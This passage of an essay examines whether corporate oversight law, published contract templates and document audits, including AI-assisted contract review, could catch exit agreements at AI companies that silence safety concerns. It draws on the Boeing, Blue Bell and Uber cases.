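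Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI start-ups. The committee's charter would largely determine whether it ever looked at staff contracts. At Boeing, no board committee's charter mentioned aircraft safety, and the committee responsible for risk concentrated on finance.

### Directors' duty of oversight

OpenAI's operating company, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet are all Delaware corporations. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have recognised that directors can fail in their duty of oversight either by making no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to the board, or by consciously ignoring such a system's warnings. Stockholders who sue must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

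The ice cream maker Blue Bell is an example of the first failure. In 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. Stockholders sued, and after a lower court dismissed the case, Delaware's Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) because the board appeared to have made no effort to monitor food safety. The board had no food safety committee and received no regular reports on the subject, and its minutes recorded no discussion of the repeated positive tests for listeria, according to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations. The court answered that nominal compliance didn't mean the board itself was monitoring safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

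The Boeing case followed two crashes of the company's 737 MAX aircraft, in 2018 and 2019. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), the judge's opinion allowing the main claim to proceed, recounts that the audit committee gave the first crash "slices of five-minute blocks". The committee discussed supply chains, factory disruption and legal issues. The chief executive decided when to update the board and what to tell it, and he kept assuring directors that the plane was safe. A retired director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

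Boeing's lawyers pointed to board slides that described safety as an "enduring value". Vice Chancellor Zurn held that "safety taglines" were no substitute for rigorous oversight. A court could reach the same conclusion about an AI company's directors if they relied on a charter or mission statement and never asked whether managers followed it.

At that stage the judge had to accept the stockholders' factual allegations, and the decision did not find Boeing's directors liable. The case then settled for $237.5 million, as JD Supra reports, and the directors' insurers paid. Final judgments are very rare. On a Columbia Law School blog, Yehonatan Shiman describes an $8 billion claim against Meta's leaders in July 2025 as perhaps the first such case involving a public company's director to reach trial. The parties settled on its second day.

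### Whether the duty covers an AI lab's commitments

A court could easily treat dangerous models as a central risk for an AI company. Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, argues that the risks AI products pose to their users are becoming "mission-critical", the term Delaware courts used for food and aircraft safety. He cites a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time so that it could launch before a competitor. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that directors may need a system for monitoring AI agents if much of the company's work depends on them.

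Directors' duty of oversight is harder to apply to a voluntary safety commitment. Blue Bell and Boeing worked in regulated industries, whereas an AI company's board can usually rewrite a voluntary promise. California's SB 53 narrows this difference by requiring large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and banning contracts that block certain reports. Directors who never check whether the company obeys those rules are closer to the position of Blue Bell's directors.

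Even so, a court probably wouldn't call a severance template mission-critical by itself. A claim might have a better chance if the clause frightened staff into keeping information from the board, because Zurn counted it against Boeing's board that employees had no internal system for bringing safety concerns to directors. But OpenAI's clause banned disparagement to third parties and Google's banned public criticism, and neither seems to have stopped anyone from writing to a director.

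The stockholders would also have to show that the company itself lost something, and keeping employees silent may save a company money for years. If an engineer who was barred from speaking knew about a flaw that later caused a disaster, stockholders might have a good claim, but only after the disaster.

OpenAI's directors must also disregard stockholders' financial interests and consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has monitored the company's restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this condition, among others, in 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also keeps the nonprofit in control of the company. A critic could argue that using exit papers to gag safety researchers is a safety decision. OpenAI could reply that exit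 papers are an HR matter, and it is unclear who would win.

Officers of Delaware corporations also have a duty of oversight. A court established this in a 2023 case in which McDonald's stockholders accused the company's former head of HR of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. An HR chief who learns that exit papers are unlawfully deterring reports might therefore have to tell the board. Her duty is much less certain if the papers are lawful but contradict the company's values.

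Gadinis writes that the duty of oversight "requires attention without specifying conclusions". A board that read a gagging clause, discussed it properly and decided to keep it would probably satisfy *Caremark*. The law may give directors a reason to look at the clause, but it leaves most of the decision to them.

### Employees who object

The person signing a document is the best judge of whether it frightens her. Asking for her objections also takes the company little extra work, since she has already read it. But she usually sees only her own agreement, and once she has signed, a secrecy clause may stop her from comparing it with anyone else's.

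DeepMind staff were in a better position because they still worked there. Dozens of them could discuss their contracts together, and Google needed their cooperation. The OpenAI employee who objected through a lawyer was alone and leaving, and OpenAI responded with a different threat.

Objections to a bad clause aren't necessarily rare. Suppose each departing employee has a 5% chance of objecting. Over 40 departures, the chance that at least one will object is

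1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

The company may still learn nothing if different managers handle the departures and nobody keeps a record. It could log every objection and send the clause to someone outside HR after the second objection.

OpenAI's whistleblowing policy has no obvious route for complaints about a lawful exit clause that contradicts the company's values. Such a clause is not a concern about OpenAI's technology, and it may not violate any policy. But the whistleblowing policy does encourage staff to raise anything that threatens the company's ability to carry out its mission, so an employee could report the clause. The company could make that easier by listing contract wording as a reportable concern and saying who will review it.

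### Publication

Publication worked fastest at OpenAI and Anthropic, but in both cases someone outside the company started it. A company could publish its own employment and separation templates. Recruits could then show them to a lawyer before accepting a job, journalists could compare them with the company's promises, and former staff could check whether their own versions differed. If Google had published DeepMind's employment contract, someone would probably have noticed the lifetime ban years earlier.

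A company can get expert advice just by publishing its whistleblowing policy. OpenAI put its three-page policy online, and AIWI reviewed it. The review may or may not have led to the later improvements.

Published templates would not include negotiated changes, old versions or the emails that accompany an agreement, so they might not have shown OpenAI's seven-day deadline. Companies may also worry that lawyers for former employees will search the templates for weaknesses, which is a poor reason for secrecy because any employee who has received the agreement can already show it to her lawyer before signing.

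### Uber's outside review

Uber is the best-known example of a technology company whose board ordered a thorough review of its HR practices. On 19 February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published an account of harassment and retaliation there. The next day Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and Tammy Albarrán, his partner at the law firm Covington & Burling. On 1 March the board set up a special committee to oversee their work.

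The committee asked the lawyers to examine the workplace conditions Fowler had described and to assess whether Uber's policies could prevent and correct such problems. It also asked how Uber could make its commitment to diversity and inclusion real in employees' daily experience. This second question resembles the problem at AI companies, where a stated value may have little effect on how the company treats its staff.

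Covington & Burling (2017) interviewed more than 200 current and former employees, ran anonymous online focus groups and searched databases holding over 3 million documents. Several of their recommendations would help a company control its contracts:

- Log and track all settlement and separation agreements with employees, partly to ensure "consistency in terms".
- Appoint one "owner" of HR policies, who drafts and updates them and keeps the relevant information.
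- Have a senior executive carry out the reforms and report to the board on progress, starting within three months.
- Rewrite the company's 14 cultural values and drop those that people had used to justify bad behaviour.

A consistency check would catch unusually harsh terms given to one employee but miss a gagging clause that appeared in every agreement. The published recommendations didn't mention non-disparagement clauses or mandatory arbitration, which had kept complaints out of public view. They also included exit interviews with "neutral third parties (such as Human Resources representatives)", although an employee objecting to documents HR has just given her has little reason to consider HR neutral.

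The board unanimously adopted every recommendation, and Uber's *Statement on Covington & Burling Recommendations* (2017) linked to the full list. Uber did not publish the underlying findings, so outsiders could not judge whether the reforms matched what the investigators had found. Tech.co's *Everything You Need to Know About Uber Amidst the Chaos* quotes Fowler's complaint that the matter was "not about diversity and inclusion, it's about laws being broken".

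Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, resigned as chief executive about a week later, under pressure from investors. In May 2018 the company stopped forcing individual sexual harassment claims into arbitration and stopped requiring people who settled them to keep their experiences secret. This most important change to the paperwork came almost a year after the review. In 2019 Uber agreed to pay $4.4 million to settle federal charges of harassment and retaliation, and accepted three years of outside monitoring. Much of the conduct dated from before the review, so the settlement does not show that the reforms failed.

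The review also missed a serious contract problem outside its scope. In November 2017 Uber revealed that hackers had stolen data on 57 million people the year before. Uber had paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign non-disclosure agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A complete log of employees' agreements wouldn't have included these, so an audit should also cover contracts with outsiders.

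### A document audit, step by step

An audit for an AI company could work as follows:

1. List the stated values in terms specific enough to test. "We welcome openness" is too vague. "Former staff may publicly raise safety concerns" is specific enough to compare with a clause. The list should include policies, public filings and promises that executives have made at staff meetings.
2. Collect every template the company has used, the signed versions, the equity papers and the messages that HR sent with them. Start with payroll's list of people who have left, because a search of the contracts folder won't show which contracts are missing. Include foreign offices, contractors and outside evaluators.
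3. Match clauses to values, reading together all the documents that one person received.
4. Ask how a frightened reader would take each clause. Give the papers to people without legal training and ask, for example, whether they could tell a journalist that a model had failed a safety test. If most of them say no and the company says yes, the wording is bad even if a lawyer thinks it is clear.
5. Amend the templates, withdraw old copies from shared folders, and sign a binding release for everyone who accepted the earlier wording.
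6. Notify each signer individually, in a letter that says what has changed and that she may tell other people about it. Report to the board how many people signed and how many the company has reached.

If 400 people signed the bad clause and letters reach only 340, the board should hear about the other 60. The company should repeat the audit whenever it changes an important commitment or adopts a new template.

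### How many agreements to read

Reading a random sample is a quick way to discover a common problem. Suppose 5% of a large collection of signed agreements contain a bad clause. The chance that any one agreement is clean is 0.95, so a sample of 59 will include at least one bad one with probability

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%.

The result depends on which set of documents the auditor samples. If the company removed the clause from its template last year, an auditor who reads only the current template will miss it in contracts signed earlier. Google's new contracts for UK staff, for example, would have looked fine while employees on older contracts remained under the lifetime ban.

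Rare clauses are harder to find. If only 1% of agreements are bad, a sample of 59 will miss all of them about 55% of the time, and the auditor would need 299 for the same 95% chance. A warning that the company sent to just one difficult employee is harder still. In a collection of 400 agreements, a sample of 59 has only a

59 ÷ 400 ≈ 15%

chance of including it. The auditor should therefore read every agreement that someone negotiated or disputed, and use random sampling for the rest.

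A clean sample of 59 agreements gives the auditor reasonable confidence that fewer than 5% contain a bad clause, but if there are 1,000 agreements, almost 50 people could still have signed one. If she does find a bad clause, she has to search the whole collection for everyone else who signed it so that the company can notify them.

### Cost, privilege and independence

Suppose a company has 1,000 signed agreements and a lawyer who charges $500 an hour needs half an hour for each. Reading all of them would cost $250,000, and reading 59 would cost $14,750. The company can often do better than either by using ordinary software to group agreements with identical wording. If there are only 40 versions, apart from names, dates and amounts, reading one of each costs

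40 × 0.5 × $500 = $10,000.

This costs less than the sample and also identifies everyone who signed each version. Boilerplate puts a bad clause in many documents, but the shared wording also makes the clause easy to trace. Scanned papers, missing files and negotiated changes would raise the cost, and notifying people might cost more than the reading.

Companies often ask lawyers to run sensitive reviews so that legal privilege will cover the advice. Privilege lets an auditor write frankly that a clause may be unlawful, but it also lets the company keep the auditor's report secret. Privilege doesn't cover the contracts or the number of people who signed them. A company could keep the legal advice confidential and publish a separate factual report with the wording of each bad clause, the number of signers and the corrections.

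The auditor should be independent of the people who wrote or used the documents. That rules out the law firm that supplied the template and anyone who reports to the head of HR. Holder had already worked for Uber on another matter, and two of the company's early investors publicly questioned his independence. An AI company could have a board committee choose the auditor, and include a former employee who has no equity left and knows how it felt to receive the documents.

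### What AI can add

AI models can read thousands of contracts quickly, but the published evidence on their accuracy is out of date. In February 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, compared four legal AI products with human lawyers. The best product scored 75% at extracting specified information from legal documents, against 71% for the lawyers. The lawyers were better at suggesting and checking changes to contracts, scoring 80% against 65%. Models have improved greatly since then, so the AI scores probably understate what a company could achieve in late 2026.

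*ContractEval*, another 2025 test, found that models with downloadable weights were more likely than closed ones to wrongly report that a contract had no relevant clause. A company may prefer a downloadable model because running it on its own computers keeps personnel files private. Neither test measured whether models notice when a lawful clause contradicts a promise made elsewhere, which is the harder task in a values audit.

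Suppose 50 of the 1,000 agreements contain a bad clause. A model finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. Lawyers then have to read

45 + 95 = 140

agreements, at a cost of $35,000, and five bad ones remain among the other 860. A random check of 59 of those would find at least one of the five only about 30% of the time. The auditor can estimate the model's miss rate beforehand by mixing in agreements that she already knows are bad. If it finds only 36 of 40, she should expect it to miss about a tenth of the rest, provided the test agreements resemble them.

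Grouping identical documents first would remove much of this problem, and the model could then mainly review negotiated agreements and combinations of documents. It should be given everything one employee received, along with the company's stated values, and should quote the wording behind each warning so a lawyer can check it.

AI review also creates a record of what the company knew. Matera (2026) argues that automated oversight can make directors' good faith harder to prove, because the systems are opaque, but also gives courts more records to judge it by. If a review showed HR that an exit agreement contradicted the company's safety policy and nobody acted, the log could be used against the company in a lawsuit. That risk gives managers a reason not to run the check, so the board should order it and receive the results directly.

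An employee can run a smaller version of this check herself. Before signing, she could give a model her exit papers and ask what they would stop her from saying and what she would lose by refusing to sign. She would first need to confirm that her existing confidentiality agreement lets her share the papers, and the model might be wrong about the law. But it could find the sentence she needs to ask a lawyer about before the company's deadline.
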